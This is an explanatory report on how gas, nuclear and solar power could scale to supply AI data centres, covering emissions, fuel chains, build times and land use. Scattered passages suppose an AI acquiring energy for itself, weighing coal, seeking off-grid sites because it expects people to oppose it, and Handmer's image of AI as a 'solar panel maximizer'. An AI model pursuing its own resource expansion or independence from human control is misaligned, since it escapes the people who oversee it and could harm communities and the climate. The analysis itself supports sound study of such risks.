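Air is mostly nitrogen and oxygen, and in a hot enough flame the two combine into nitrogen oxides (NOx). One of these, nitrogen dioxide, irritates the lungs and can worsen asthma. NOx also reacts with organic vapours in sunlight, often many kilometres downwind, to form ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Some NOx later turns into fine particles by reacting with ammonia from farms.

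Gas plants emit some fine particles, or PM2.5, directly. These particles are less than 2.5 micrometres across, roughly a thirtieth of the width of a hair, which is small enough to get deep into the lungs and enter the bloodstream. Long exposure raises the risk of heart attacks, strokes and lung disease. Coal plants emit far more of these particles, along with mercury and sulphur dioxide, and the sulphur dioxide forms more particles in the air. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in 2007, from European data, that air pollution causes about 25 deaths for each terawatt-hour of electricity generated from coal and about 3 for each generated from gas. Modern filters have reduced both death rates in rich countries, but coal's is still much higher.

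Operators can remove most of the NOx by injecting ammonia into the exhaust and passing the mixture over a catalyst. Bird and colleagues estimate total NOx emissions of 44,281 short tons a year from the 74 plants they studied, or about 310 tons per gigawatt, assuming the controls that federal rules require. The fuel cells that replaced the gas plants in New Mexico's Project Jupiter would emit about 15 tons per gigawatt.

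xAI's first turbines in Memphis show what can happen without such controls. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposes the project, estimated in 2025 that 35 turbines with a combined capacity of 422 MW could emit 1,200 to 2,000 short tons of NOx a year. Per gigawatt, that is 9 to 15 times the average for the planned plants. Like the permit figures, it is a calculation of what the turbines could emit and not a measurement of what they did.

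Measurements around the site are less conclusive. Researchers at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, found from satellite data that peak nitrogen dioxide levels in the immediate area had risen by 79% since before xAI arrived. But a satellite measures the whole column of air above an area several kilometres wide, and that part of Memphis also has a refinery, a steel mill and a large gas power plant. The weather on a few days can also change a peak considerably.

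In June 2025, a laboratory hired by the city of Memphis sampled the air at three places and reported no dangerous levels of the pollutants it tested for. The tests covered only two days and left out ozone. The turbines added NOx to air that was already poor, but nobody has established how much illness they caused.

The Houston Advanced Research Center (HARC), a non-profit, modelled how data centres could affect air quality across Texas by 2031, combining four ways of powering them with three forecasts of demand. In the model, NOx emissions rose by 35% when data centres used the grid and built their own wind and solar power, and by nearly 400% when they relied on gas generators at their sites, according to Truthout's *Nearly 300 Planned Data Center Projects Threaten Texas’s Air Quality Progress*. HARC's Carlos Gamarra says an on-site gas engine emits about four times as much NOx as grid power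 for the same data centre.

Sources disagree about a middle scenario, in which NOx rises by 136% and returns to about its 2004 level. Truthout links it to data centres that rely mainly on gas plants, while UA.News' *Texas data centers could return pollution to 2000s levels* says it describes all planned data centres running on the grid's expected mix of sources. The UA.News version fits the other results better, since on-site gas is already the case that produces the rise of nearly 400%. In the middle scenario, fine particles from the power sector more than triple, and CO2 is 90% above its 2025 level.

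HARC's worst-case figure of 400% is hard to reconcile with the permits. The Environmental Integrity Project found that the 32 gas plants planned for data centres in Texas could emit 20,000 tons of NOx a year at full output, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Texas power plants already emit roughly 100,000 tons or more, so the new plants would add a fifth at most. Reaching 400% would take many more generators than developers have proposed so far, much weaker controls, or both, so the figure is better read as a warning about uncontrolled engines than as a forecast.

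### Wells, mines, water and noise

A gas plant takes up little land, but its fuel supply spreads over a much larger area. A gigawatt of simple-cycle turbines running all year burns about 2.5 billion cubic metres of gas. A productive American shale well yields around half a billion cubic metres over its life, most of it in the first few years, so each gigawatt needs roughly five new wells every year it runs. Drillers can put several wells on one pad of a few hectares. They frack each well by forcing in tens of millions of litres of water, sand and chemicals to crack the rock. Salty and sometimes radioactive water comes back up, and pumping it underground for disposal has set off earthquakes in Oklahoma and West Texas.

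Pipelines cross much more land than the wells occupy. Pipeline owners keep a strip perhaps 15 metres wide clear of trees, which divides forests into smaller pieces, although farmers can usually plant crops over a buried line. Compressor stations along the route burn some of the gas to push the rest forward, and they add noise and NOx.

Coal damages land more than gas does. A one-gigawatt coal plant burns about 3.5 million tonnes of coal a year, and surface mines strip away soil and rock to reach it. In Appalachia, companies have blasted the tops off mountains and dumped the rubble in valleys, burying streams. Water that runs through old mines can become acidic and carry metals into rivers for decades. The plant also produces several hundred thousand tonnes of ash a year, which contains arsenic and other toxic elements. In 2008, a dam failed at an ash pond in Kingston, Tennessee, and released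 about 4 million cubic metres of wet ash onto the surrounding land and into a river.

Simple-cycle turbines and piston engines are inefficient, but they need little water because they release their heat into the air. A combined-cycle plant with cooling towers evaporates about 0.8 litres per kilowatt-hour and a coal plant about 2.6 litres. For one gigawatt over a year, that comes to about 7 billion and 23 billion litres. Either plant can use air cooling instead, and often has to in a dry region such as West Texas, but this makes it somewhat less efficient. The data centre may also need a lot of water for its own cooling.

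Generators at a data centre run day and night, so neighbours get no quiet hours. Each doubling of the number of identical machines adds 3 decibels. The 41 turbines that Mississippi approved for xAI would together be about 16 decibels louder than one turbine, which most people would hear as roughly three times as loud. On open ground, a listener would have to stand more than six times as far away for the noise to drop to the level of a single turbine. Silencers and walls help, but are least effective against the low-frequency hum, which also passes through the walls of houses.

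### One terawatt, and all the reserves

All of these effects grow with the amount of power generated. One terawatt of gas power running for a year would produce 8,760 terawatt-hours, more than a quarter of the electricity the world uses now. Simple-cycle turbines, which emit 0.56 kg of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, would emit 4.9 billion tonnes producing that much. Combined-cycle plants would emit 3.2 billion tonnes and coal plants nearly 9 billion. The world now emits about 38 billion tonnes a year from fossil fuels.

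The turbines would also need about 5,000 new gas wells every year. The turbines would emit about 310,000 short tons of NOx with the controls in the American permits, or 3 to 5 million tons at the rate estimated for xAI's first turbines in Memphis. The higher range is not far below what all American vehicles, factories and power plants emit today.

Warming from CO2 is roughly proportional to the total that people have ever emitted. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) estimates 0.45°C of warming for every thousand billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. Running the terawatt of simple-cycle turbines for a year would therefore warm the planet by about 0.002°C, and running it for a decade by about 0.02°C. Leaked methane would add to this, because the estimate covers only CO2. The direct heat from burning the fuel matters only at much larger scales.

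Burning all the proven reserves would be far worse. They contain a trillion tonnes of carbon, which would form 3.67 trillion tonnes of CO2, because every 12 tonnes of carbon produce 44 tonnes of the gas. At 0.45°C per trillion tonnes of CO2, that would warm the planet by about 1.7°C, with a likely range of 1.0 to 2.3°C. The planet has already warmed by about 1.4°C, so the total would be around 3°C.

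Burning the world's gas reserves would produce roughly 400 billion tonnes of CO2 and warm the planet by only about 0.2°C, not counting leaks. Coal makes up about two-thirds of the carbon in fossil fuel reserves and an even larger share of the resources. The simple ratio of warming to emissions becomes unreliable for quantities as large as the full resources, but in climate models, releasing five trillion tonnes of carbon causes roughly 6 to 10°C of warming. Whether an AI would turn to coal once gas ran short therefore matters far more for the climate than which gas generators it bought first.

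## How fast can nuclear fission expand, and what does it leave behind?

A nuclear plant uses the heat from fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, to make steam for a turbine. Because nothing burns, it releases almost none of the carbon dioxide and smoke that gas and coal plants do. An AI could get this power by buying it from a running reactor, restarting a closed one or building a new one. A purchase can take effect within months. The current American restarts are taking roughly three to five years, and a new reactor in the United States or Europe takes well over a decade, including planning.

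### Buying from reactors that already run

The world's 440 or so reactors have a capacity of about 400 GW, and technology companies have begun to sign contracts for large amounts of it. According to Krishnan (2026), in *Google, Constellation Nuclear Deal Adds Capacity to Mid-Atlantic Grid*, Google signed a 15-year agreement in October 2026 for 2,700 MW from Constellation, an American power company, whose existing reactors can supply it without new construction.

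For the same reason, the agreement adds no capacity, as The Vanguard USA's *Google backs 890 MW nuclear uprates, DOE offers Vistra $4.2B* points out. Gas or coal plants often replace the power that other customers lose, so an AI that bought nuclear power this way could raise emissions about as much as one that bought gas power directly. The exception is a contract that saves a reactor from closing, but few owners want to close one at today's prices.

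A contract also doesn't provide a grid connection, so a new data centre may have to wait years for one. Amazon avoided this wait in Pennsylvania by buying a data-centre campus already connected to a nuclear plant.

Owners can get more power from a running reactor by fitting better turbines and steam generators, an upgrade the industry calls an uprate. Google has agreed to buy 890 MW that Constellation will add at 11 reactors between 2028 and the end of 2032. The work will cost more than $4.3 billion, or about $4,800 per kilowatt, which is close to the price of an off-grid gas plant. Vistra, another power company, plans to add 433 MW at three plants. Amazon is backing the addition of 190 MW at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland between 2030 and 2032, according to FOX 5 DC's *Amazon, Constellation back expansion of Maryland’s only nuclear plant*. These projects add up to 1.5 GW, roughly the capacity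 of the turbines xAI installed around Memphis in two years.

### Restarting closed reactors

Three closed American plants are preparing to run again, with up to $4.4 billion in federal loans. No commercial reactor is known to have generated electricity again after its owner began decommissioning it, according to KSL's *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand*.

| Plant | Capacity | Closed | Main customer | Expected return |
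|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades, Michigan | 805 MW | May 2022 | Two rural power cooperatives | By March 2027 |
| Crane, Pennsylvania | 835 MW | 2019 | Microsoft | 2027 |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa | 615 MW | August 2020 | Google | Early 2029 |

Palisades is the furthest along. Its owner, Holtec, had planned to generate power in autumn 2025, according to Michigan Public's *Fuel loading to resume at Palisades after workers remove damaged fuel assembly* (2026). Then inspections found cracks in about 1,400 steam generator tubes, which carry heat from the reactor's water to the turbine's. Workers began loading fuel in August 2026, but one fuel assembly, a bundle of rods holding uranium, tipped by 30 degrees. Holtec had a machine designed and built in two weeks to retrieve it. By 30 November all 204 assemblies were in place, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to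 restart* (2026), but the reactor still had to pass tests before it could start.

Crane's owner, Constellation, needed room on the grid for the plant. World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026) reports that in June federal regulators let the company transfer 760 MW of connection rights from another plant in Philadelphia. Hundreds of workers lost their jobs when Duane Arnold closed, and most left the area, according to Iowa Public Radio's *U.S. Department of Energy loans $1.9 billion to help restart Duane Arnold* (2026). An AI with plenty of money could pay for repairs at such a plant, but it would still need licensed operators.

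The three restarts will supply 2.25 GW, and the United States has few other closed reactors that could be repaired. Japan has more than a dozen idle ones. Restarts could supply several large data centres, but they can't support repeated doubling.

### Building new reactors

The table gives the time from pouring the first concrete to connecting the reactor to the grid. Design, licensing and site preparation usually add several years before that.

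| Reactor | Construction | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Zhangzhou 1, China | 2019–2024 | 5 years |
| Shin Hanul 2, South Korea | 2013–2023 | 10½ years |
| Vogtle 3, United States | 2013–2023 | 10 years |
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland | 2005–2022 | 16½ years |
| Flamanville 3, France | 2007–2024 | 17 years |

South Korea used to build reactors in about five years, but political opposition and extra safety checks delayed its recent ones. China now builds the most reactors by far, with more than 30 under construction. Even so, the world adds fewer gigawatts a year than in the mid-1980s, when about 30 GW of reactors started up each year.

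Technology companies are also backing small reactors, which developers hope to make largely in factories. None of the four designs below has yet supplied commercial electricity.

| Developer and reactor | Size | Backer or customer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-energy, Xe-100 | 80 MW | Amazon | Construction permit for four units in November 2026 |
| TerraPower, Natrium | 345 MW | Meta | Construction permit for a first plant in Wyoming in early 2026 |
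| Kairos Power, Hermes 2 | 50 MW | Google | Planned for 2030; a smaller test reactor is under construction in Tennessee |
| Oklo, Aurora | 75 MW | Meta | Broke ground in Idaho in 2025, after regulators rejected its first application in 2022 |

X-energy's permit was the third that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had issued for an advanced reactor in 2026 (NRC, 2026). It allows construction of a 320 MW plant at Dow's chemical works in Texas. But Dow hasn't decided to build the plant, and running it would require a separate licence, according to Chemical Processing's *Dow's Texas Nuclear Project Receives NRC Construction Permit*. Dow expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027 and to start the reactors in the early 2030s.

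### Regulation or construction?

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Carl Shulman argues that safety regulation held fission back by making a technology that was already much safer than fossil fuels too expensive to compete in most countries. France gets cheap electricity from its reactors, while Germany and Japan turned against theirs after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Shulman is right about safety, as Markandya and Wilkinson put nuclear power below 0.1 deaths per terawatt-hour, far less than coal or gas. However, his argument is mainly about cost, and even a cheap reactor could take years to build.

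The other explanation is that large facilities take a long time to build under any rules. A big reactor needs a deep foundation, a thick concrete containment building and many kilometres of pipe and cable. Workers have to do much of this in sequence, so hiring more of them speeds up construction only to a point.

The fastest reactor projects take three to five years. Japan connected Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 to the grid in 1996, a little over three years after pouring the first concrete, and China now needs about five years for designs it has built before. Reactor size seems to explain that much time, so the extra five to twelve years in the United States and Europe must have another cause.

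Regulation is part of the cause, but inexperience may matter as much. Vogtle's builders started with an unfinished design and suppliers who were out of practice, and the reactor's designer, Westinghouse, went bankrupt in 2017. China's first reactor of the same design, Sanmen 1, took nine years to build, despite a supportive government and a large nuclear workforce.

Recent American cases also suggest that faster regulators would remove only some of the delays. The NRC reviewed X-energy's Texas application in 18 months, but the developers had been in talks with the agency since 2018, according to Port Lavaca Wave's *NRC approves construction permit for X-energy and Dow project*. Cracked tubes and a tipped fuel assembly, which no rule change would have fixed, delayed the Palisades restart. Larson (2026), in *Nuclear Plant Restarts Show What Government Can Do With a Clear Mandate*, nevertheless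 treats the three restarts, including Palisades, as a lesson in regulatory speed.

Shulman's explanation therefore accounts better for the high cost of Western reactors than for the minimum time needed to build one. An AI with a friendly government might avoid most of the Western delay, but it would still have to wait out that minimum, which matters more the faster it wants to grow. Suppose a reactor takes four years to build and the fleet has to double every year. The fleet must be 16 times as large in four years, so 15 reactors must be under construction for every one running. With gas engines that take 18 months to arrive, fewer than two would have to be on order for every one running.

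Small factory-built reactors could shorten the minimum build time, because a factory can work on many units at once and leave much less to do at the site. The early record is poor, though. China's HTR-PM, which uses the same kind of fuel and coolant as X-energy's design, took nine years to build and has a capacity of only 210 MW. It was the first of its kind, so later units should be quicker, but nobody has yet shown by how much.

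The best candidate for fast expansion may be a reactor small enough to leave the factory in one piece. The start-up Radiant is developing a 1 MW reactor and hopes to make 50 a year. A factory would have to finish about ten a day to match the 3.5 GW of gas engines that INNIO could produce in 2025. On 23 November 2026 the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, introduced a faster review for designs that the Department of Energy or the military has already authorised, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026). But Radiant is seeking a licence only to receive, store and prepare fuel, and will need further approval to fuel and test reactors.

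Small reactors could in principle solve the size problem, but only after someone has built the factories to make them, and those factories are also large.

### From the mine to the reactor

A reactor can't use uranium straight from the ground. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the type of atom that most reactors split, and they need fuel with 3 to 5%. The fuel passes through four steps:

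- **Mining.** Companies dig up ore or dissolve the uranium underground and pump it out. Kazakhstan supplies about 40% of the world's total.
- **Conversion.** Chemical plants turn the uranium into a compound that becomes a gas when heated. Only a handful of large plants do this.
- **Enrichment.** Fast-spinning centrifuges separate the slightly lighter uranium-235 from the rest. Four companies, from Russia, China and Western Europe, own nearly all of the capacity.
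- **Fabrication.** Factories press the enriched uranium into ceramic pellets and seal them in metal rods, made to fit a particular type of reactor.

The amounts follow from a short calculation. A gigawatt of electricity for a year is 365 gigawatt-days. At 33% efficiency, that takes about 1,100 gigawatt-days of heat, and a tonne of fuel yields around 50, so the reactors use 22 tonnes. If the fuel is 4.5% uranium-235 and the enrichment plant leaves 0.22% in its waste, each tonne of fuel requires

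(4.5 − 0.22) ÷ (0.71 − 0.22) ≈ 8.7 tonnes of natural uranium

or about 190 tonnes for the year. A new reactor's first load of fuel weighs three or four times as much as a year's refill, so a growing fleet needs more fuel than these figures suggest.

Enrichment is currently the most constrained step in the fuel supply. Russia supplied nearly 26% of the enriched uranium for American reactors in 2025, according to WMUK's *Holtec begins refueling Palisades' nuclear reactor* (2026), and the last exemptions from the American ban on these imports end in 2028. Many small reactors also need uranium enriched to between 5 and 20%, which hardly anyone outside Russia produces commercially. In 2022 TerraPower delayed its first plant by at least two years because it had lost its only supplier of this fuel.

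Over a longer period of fast growth, mining would probably limit expansion. A company can add centrifuges to an enrichment plant in a few years, while a new mine often takes 10 to 15 years to go from discovery to production. Enrichment plants could cut the need for natural uranium by about 17% if they extracted enough uranium-235 to leave a concentration of only 0.1% in the waste, but this would take over 40% more enrichment work.

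The fuel chain also makes fission difficult for an AI to use without a government's permission. Enrichment plants can make material for bombs, so governments license them and inspectors track the uranium. An AI could buy gas from hundreds of companies, but only a few could sell it reactor fuel, and all of them would want to identify the buyer.

### Land, water and emissions

Fission uses very little land for the electricity it produces. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe estimated in 2021 that nuclear power, including its mines, occupies about 0.3 square metres per megawatt-hour produced in a year. That comes to 2.6 square kilometres for a one-gigawatt plant running all year.

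Nuclear fission has low life-cycle emissions, which come mostly from mining, enrichment and making steel and concrete. Estimates range from about 5 to 12 kg of CO2-equivalent per megawatt-hour, compared with 450 kg for a combined-cycle gas plant. A long construction time adds to emissions if the AI burns gas while it waits. Running simple-cycle turbines for ten years would emit more than a reactor would save over the following decade by replacing a combined-cycle plant.

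In normal operation, mining damages land more than any other stage of nuclear power. Ore with 0.1% uranium leaves about 190,000 tonnes of tailings (crushed waste rock) per gigawatt-year, in the same range as the ash from a coal plant. The tailings keep most of the ore's radioactivity and give off radon, a radioactive gas, so owners have to keep them covered for centuries. In 1979 a tailings dam at Church Rock, New Mexico, failed and released more than 300,000 cubic metres of acidic, radioactive water into a river that Navajo families used for their livestock.

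More than half of the world's uranium now comes from wells that pump a solution through the ore underground. This method leaves no heaps of tailings, but it contaminates the groundwater around the ore, and companies rarely restore that water completely.

Reactors need as much cooling water as coal plants. With cooling towers, they evaporate about 2.5 litres per kilowatt-hour, or 22 billion litres a year for one gigawatt. A plant that size without towers takes in around 47 cubic metres of river or sea water every second and returns it about 10°C warmer. The intake kills fish and larvae, and the warm water can harm wildlife downstream. French reactors reduce their output in some heatwaves to protect rivers, which is also when data centres need the most cooling.

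### Spent fuel and accidents

The 22 tonnes of fuel that a one-gigawatt reactor uses in a year come out weighing almost the same but much more radioactive. Operators keep spent fuel under water for several years and then move it into steel and concrete casks, filling about two with each year's fuel. The casks take up little space and have a good safety record, but the fuel stays more radioactive than the ore it came from for more than 100,000 years. Finland has built the first deep repository for spent fuel, but most other countries have no agreed site.

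About 1% of spent fuel is plutonium, which can be used in weapons once it is chemically separated from the rest. That gives governments another reason to watch whoever runs the reactors.

A severe accident can make far more land unusable than the plant and its mines ever occupied. Forty years after the Chernobyl explosion, the closed areas around the plant, in Ukraine and Belarus, still cover about 4,700 square kilometres. After Fukushima, Japan evacuated about 1,150 square kilometres and has since reopened most of it, but around 300 remain closed. The main long-lasting contaminant in both places is caesium-137, which loses half its radioactivity every 30 years. Wildlife has returned to the land around Chernobyl because so few people live there.

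### One terawatt of fission

One terawatt of average output is a little over three times what the world's reactors produce now. Producing that much would require about 1,100 one-gigawatt reactors running at a capacity factor of 90%. Building that many at the record pace of the 1980s would take 37 years.

| | 1 GW for a year | 1 TW for a year | World today, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 190 t | 190,000 t | about 60,000 t mined |
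| Fresh fuel, and later spent fuel | 22 t | 22,000 t | about 10,000 t of spent fuel |

Uranium mines would have to produce more than three times as much as they do now, and at that rate known deposits on land would last about 40 years. Roughly every three years, the reactors would produce 70,000 tonnes of waste, the legal limit for Yucca Mountain, the repository that the United States planned in Nevada but never opened.

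The plants and mines would occupy about 2,600 square kilometres, about the size of Luxembourg. They would cause emissions of 44 to 105 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year, at most about 2% of the carbon dioxide from simple-cycle turbines of the same output.

The accident risk is harder to estimate. In about 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, two accidents have closed large areas of land. At that rate, 1,100 reactors would have one every nine years. The Chernobyl reactor lacked a proper containment building, and designers of modern reactors calculate a much lower risk. If the rate fell to one in 100,000 reactor-years, the fleet would have one about every 90 years.

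Even an AI that didn't care about damage to the land would have a reason to prevent nuclear accidents, because an accident at one plant can lead to the shutdown of undamaged reactors elsewhere. Within 14 months of the Fukushima accident, every reactor in Japan had stopped.

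## How fast is solar growing, and what does it do to land and local climate?

Solar farms take much less time to build than nuclear reactors. Factories make more than a billion panels a year, and a panel can produce electricity as soon as a crew has bolted it to a frame and connected the cables. An AI that wanted its energy supply to keep doubling would have good reason to choose solar. But solar would require far more land than gas or fission, and batteries to supply power at night.

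### Capacity added each year

Counts of new solar capacity vary by up to 15%. Panels produce direct current (DC), which an inverter turns into the alternating current (AC) that grids use. Large solar farms usually have more panel capacity than inverter capacity, and it is often unclear which of the two a country's statistics use, especially in China. The 2024 and 2025 figures below come from IEA PVPS's *Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by an international research programme on solar panels.

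| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 554–602 GW | 608–698 GW | perhaps 500–550 GW |
| China | up to 357 GW | 350–415 GW | 124 GW by the end of October |

China accounts for almost all of the fall in 2026. It added 53.9% less solar in the first nine months than a year earlier, after changing how it pays for renewable electricity, according to pv magazine's *China's solar installations fall 54% year on year despite September rebound* (2026). The October total comes from pv magazine's *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2026).

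*Global Solar Market hits new record of 664 GW installation in 2025* (2026), published in June by the industry association SolarPower Europe, forecast that the world would add 612 GW of solar in 2026, assuming that installations in China would fall by only 24%. The estimate in the table uses the same forecast for other countries but assumes that China will install 50 to 60% as much as in 2025.

World solar capacity grew 31% during 2025, from 2,276 GW to 2,973 GW. At that rate it would double every 2.6 years. Adding 500 to 550 GW in 2026 would slow growth to 17 to 18%, for a doubling time of a little over four years. SolarPower Europe's *Global Solar Market Outlook 2026* (2026) forecasts that roughly this slower pace will last, bringing capacity to 6.6 TW by 2030. The previous edition forecast 7.1 TW.

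Solar could grow faster with the factories that already exist. IEA PVPS estimates that the world would have to install about 1 TW of panels a year to use them fully, so nearly half of their capacity may be idle in 2026. Panel prices in China have fallen by more than 60% since early 2023. An AI could order a few hundred gigawatts of panels without joining a queue, whereas buyers of large gas turbines have to wait.

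### What the panels actually produce

The world's solar panels generated 2,778 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to SolarPower Europe, or 317 GW on average. That is only 12% of their average capacity during the year, partly because many panels are on roofs in cloudy countries and grid operators sometimes turn away power at midday. Desert solar farms whose panels follow the sun can reach a capacity factor of 25 to 30%.

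The world's nuclear reactors, with 400 GW of capacity, produce about as much power on average as its solar panels, but solar is growing faster. At 12% of capacity, the panels added in 2025 will produce about 80 GW on average, three times what the reactors finished in a record year of the 1980s could deliver. The 125 GW of gas turbines and similar machines that factories may make in 2030 would have to run at about 65% of capacity to match those panels.

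Solar output would need to double six times to reach the 20 TW that humanity now uses. At the present pace that would take about 25 years.

### Running a gigawatt through the night

A data centre that needs a steady 1 GW and has no grid connection has to store enough of each day's sunshine to last until morning. S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026) works through the sizing for a site in West Texas, where panels have a capacity factor of 28.4%. It assumes that all the electricity passes through a battery, which loses a fifth of it. The panel capacity is then

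1 GW ÷ (0.284 × 0.8) ≈ 4.4 GW

S&P Global's own result, scaled from a 627 MW data centre, is 4.3 GW. The assumption is slightly pessimistic because some daytime output could go straight to the chips. The battery stores 14.4 GWh, enough for a long winter night. At S&P Global's prices, the panels would cost $4.8 billion and the batteries $3 billion.

Solar farms need about 4.17 acres per megawatt of panels, according to *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026). The site would therefore cover about 73 square kilometres, or a square 8.5 km on each side. The batteries and the data centre would take up very little of it.

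This system would fail in bad weather, because S&P Global sized it for average conditions. If clouds cut output to 30% of the average for three days, the panels would deliver about 9 gigawatt-hours a day and the chips would use 24. The battery would have to supply about 46 gigawatt-hours over the three days, more than three times what it holds. Doubling the number of panels would cut that to about 19. Extra panels are therefore often a better buy than extra batteries, even though they produce surplus power on sunny days.

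The cost of off-grid solar electricity depends more on how severe the worst cloudy spell is than on total annual sunshine. Newkirk and colleagues compared a dry site in Colorado with a foggy one in northern California that gets almost the same annual sunlight. Off-grid electricity would cost $0.21 per kilowatt-hour in Colorado and $0.61 in California.

A few generators can make the system much smaller. In *How to Make Off Grid Data Centers Affordable*, Vernon calculates that if generators supply 1% of the year's electricity, a 100 MW data centre would need 526 MW of panels in Yuma, Arizona, or 851 MW in San Antonio, Texas. At the same ratios, a 1 GW data centre would need 89 to 144 square kilometres of land.

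Farther from the equator, the gap between summer and winter solar output becomes too large for batteries to cover. *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* (2025) proposes storing hydrogen in underground salt caverns, but many places have no suitable salt deposits.

### The case for off-grid solar computing

Casey Handmer, whose company Terraform Industries wants to make fuel from solar power, argued in 2024 that new data centres shouldn't have to be connected to the grid, because nearby solar panels and batteries could supply most of their power. He reasoned that chips make a data centre so expensive, at about $50 per watt, that its owner wants to run it all the time and can afford almost any power supply that makes this possible. He estimated that panels and batteries for day-and-night operation would cost less than $4 per watt, and that owners could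 add more of both until the chips ran over 99.9% of the time.

He also expected the cost to fall, because factories make all the parts. He estimated that each doubling of total production had recently cut panel prices by 44% and battery prices by 23%.

Handmer's estimate of 20,000 acres (81 square kilometres) per gigawatt agrees closely with the other calculations. His cost estimate looks too low. S&P Global's figures imply nearly $8 per watt, and Vernon's estimate for Yuma is about $7 even after a tax credit. But even $8 per watt is only about a sixth of the cost of the data centre, so the argument still holds.

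Handmer then considers what happens if demand for computing never levels off. A solar data centre takes about $3 million of investment per acre, so its owner could outbid farmers for nearly any field. He suggests that AI may turn out to be a "solar panel maximizer" and that people have about 20 years before panels cover the whole Earth, oceans included. For that to happen, solar output would have to double about 16 times, or once every 15 months. Even at the 2025 growth rate, it would take about 40 years, twice as long as he suggests.

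Staff of the payments company Stripe and two energy firms, Paces and Scale Microgrids, tested the nearer-term part of the idea by studying off-grid data centres powered by solar panels, batteries and gas generators. pv magazine's *Off-grid solar-plus-storage could power data centers used for training AI models* (2024) reports that a system with 44% solar would cost nearly the same per unit of electricity as gas alone. One with 90% solar would cost more, but significantly less than Microsoft is paying for power from the Three Mile Island restart, now called Crane. The team found room for 1,200 GW of such data centres in the American Southwest. Scale Microgrids builds small power systems, so it has an interest in the result.

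Newkirk and colleagues have no such interest, and their study is more detailed. They modelled a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which needs about 131 MW, at 4,317 places across the United States. For each place, they designed the cheapest solar and battery system that would meet demand in 99% of hours, then compared it with a gas plant and a grid connection. A version that ran entirely on direct current cost 18% less on average than a conventional one, because it needed no inverters and lost less electricity. In West Texas, it would supply power for $0.27 per kilowatt-hour. S&P Global's figure is $0.13, largely because its system wouldn't supply enough power through a cloudy week.

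On price alone, the grid was usually cheapest, and at this size gas was cheaper than solar in most places. The ranking changed when Newkirk and colleagues counted the computing a company loses while waiting for power. At a rental price of $2.40 per chip per hour, a company with 100,000 idle chips loses $2.1 billion a year. They assumed that a solar site takes two years to build, a gas plant about four, and a grid connection between two and a half and five. The direct-current solar system was then the best choice in 85% of places. If gas took three years, solar was best in 55% and gas in 35%.

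### Why developers still buy gas

The study's four-year lead time for gas explains most of the difference between its results and what companies do. Four years is right for a plant with new turbines from the main manufacturers, but Newkirk and colleagues left out piston engines and rented machines, which developers can get in two years or less. If gas and solar both took two years, solar would no longer be available sooner, and gas would be cheaper in most places.

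The study also assumes that developers can get the land without delay. Assembling 73 square kilometres, possibly from dozens of owners, could take longer than installing the panels. And some of the safety equipment for large direct-current systems isn't on sale yet.

A company that wants its chips to run through every cloudy week has to buy enough backup generators for the whole site, so solar panels save only the cost of fuel. At $4 per million British thermal units, a gigawatt of simple-cycle turbines burns about $370 million of gas a year. An $8 billion solar and battery system that replaced 90% of that gas would take more than 20 years to pay for itself, even without interest. A smaller solar field would pay for itself sooner because the chips can use its output directly during the day, with hardly any batteries. About 1.5 GW of panels could supply roughly 40% of the electricity and pay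 for themselves in about ten years. This is probably why the Stripe team found that 44% solar cost about the same as gas alone.

Habit also matters, because data centre designers have long distrusted off-grid power and nobody has yet run a very large data centre on solar. Gage Nelson of the project management company Turner & Townsend says developers and energy suppliers have come to see off-grid gas as the ideal answer for now (quoted in Troutman, 2026).

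A few companies are trying solar on a small scale. Fierce Network's *Data centers eye solar for energy independence* describes a system that the data-centre developer Crusoe built with the battery recycler Redwood Materials and the solar firm Erthos. It stores about 63 megawatt-hours in old electric-car batteries. A 1 GW site would need well over 200 times as much storage.

An AI working for itself might weigh these problems differently. It would have no customers to complain when the chips stopped, so it could pause work in bad weather and do without generators. Newkirk and colleagues found that running 99% of the time instead of 90% was worth the extra equipment almost everywhere, but that reaching 99.9% wasn't worth it anywhere. A finished solar site also doesn't depend on a gas supplier, who could cut it off. An AI that expected people to oppose it would value this more than any developer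 does, although anyone could find a site that size in a satellite image.

### Land compared with gas, coal and nuclear

Solar fields use much more land than gas or nuclear plants, even counting the wells, mines and pipelines that supply them. The gas, coal and nuclear figures below are rounded from the 2021 study by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe. The solar range runs from the figure for a sunny site in Texas to that study's estimate for typical ground-mounted panels.

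| Source | Square metres per megawatt-hour a year | Land for 1 GW of average output |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 0.3 | 2.6 km² |
| Gas | 1 | 9 km² |
| Coal | 15 | 130 km² |
| Solar | 7–19 | 60–170 km² |

Coal and solar use about the same amount of land because surface mines are so large. But a mine has to keep moving to new ground, while a solar field can stay on the same land as long as someone replaces the panels. Gas wells also run down, but five new wells a year need only a few hectares, so gas continues to use less land than solar for decades. The table doesn't include the land that roads and pipelines break up between the wells.

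Generating one terawatt of solar power day and night would take about 73,000 square kilometres, an area somewhat larger than Ireland, based on S&P Global's sizing for West Texas. American farmers use about 120,000 square kilometres to grow maize for ethanol. An AI would have enough land for its first terawatt, but if it wanted particular places, that could cause a lot of conflict.

### Habitat, soil and farmland

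A solar field's effect on the ground depends largely on how builders prepare the site. Many crews clear the plants and level the soil, which lets rain wash the soil away and wind pick up dust. Desert soil often has a thin living crust of bacteria, lichens and moss that holds it together, and the crust can take decades or centuries to grow back. Fences keep larger animals out. In the Mojave Desert, builders have moved threatened tortoises to make room for solar plants, and relocated animals don't always survive.

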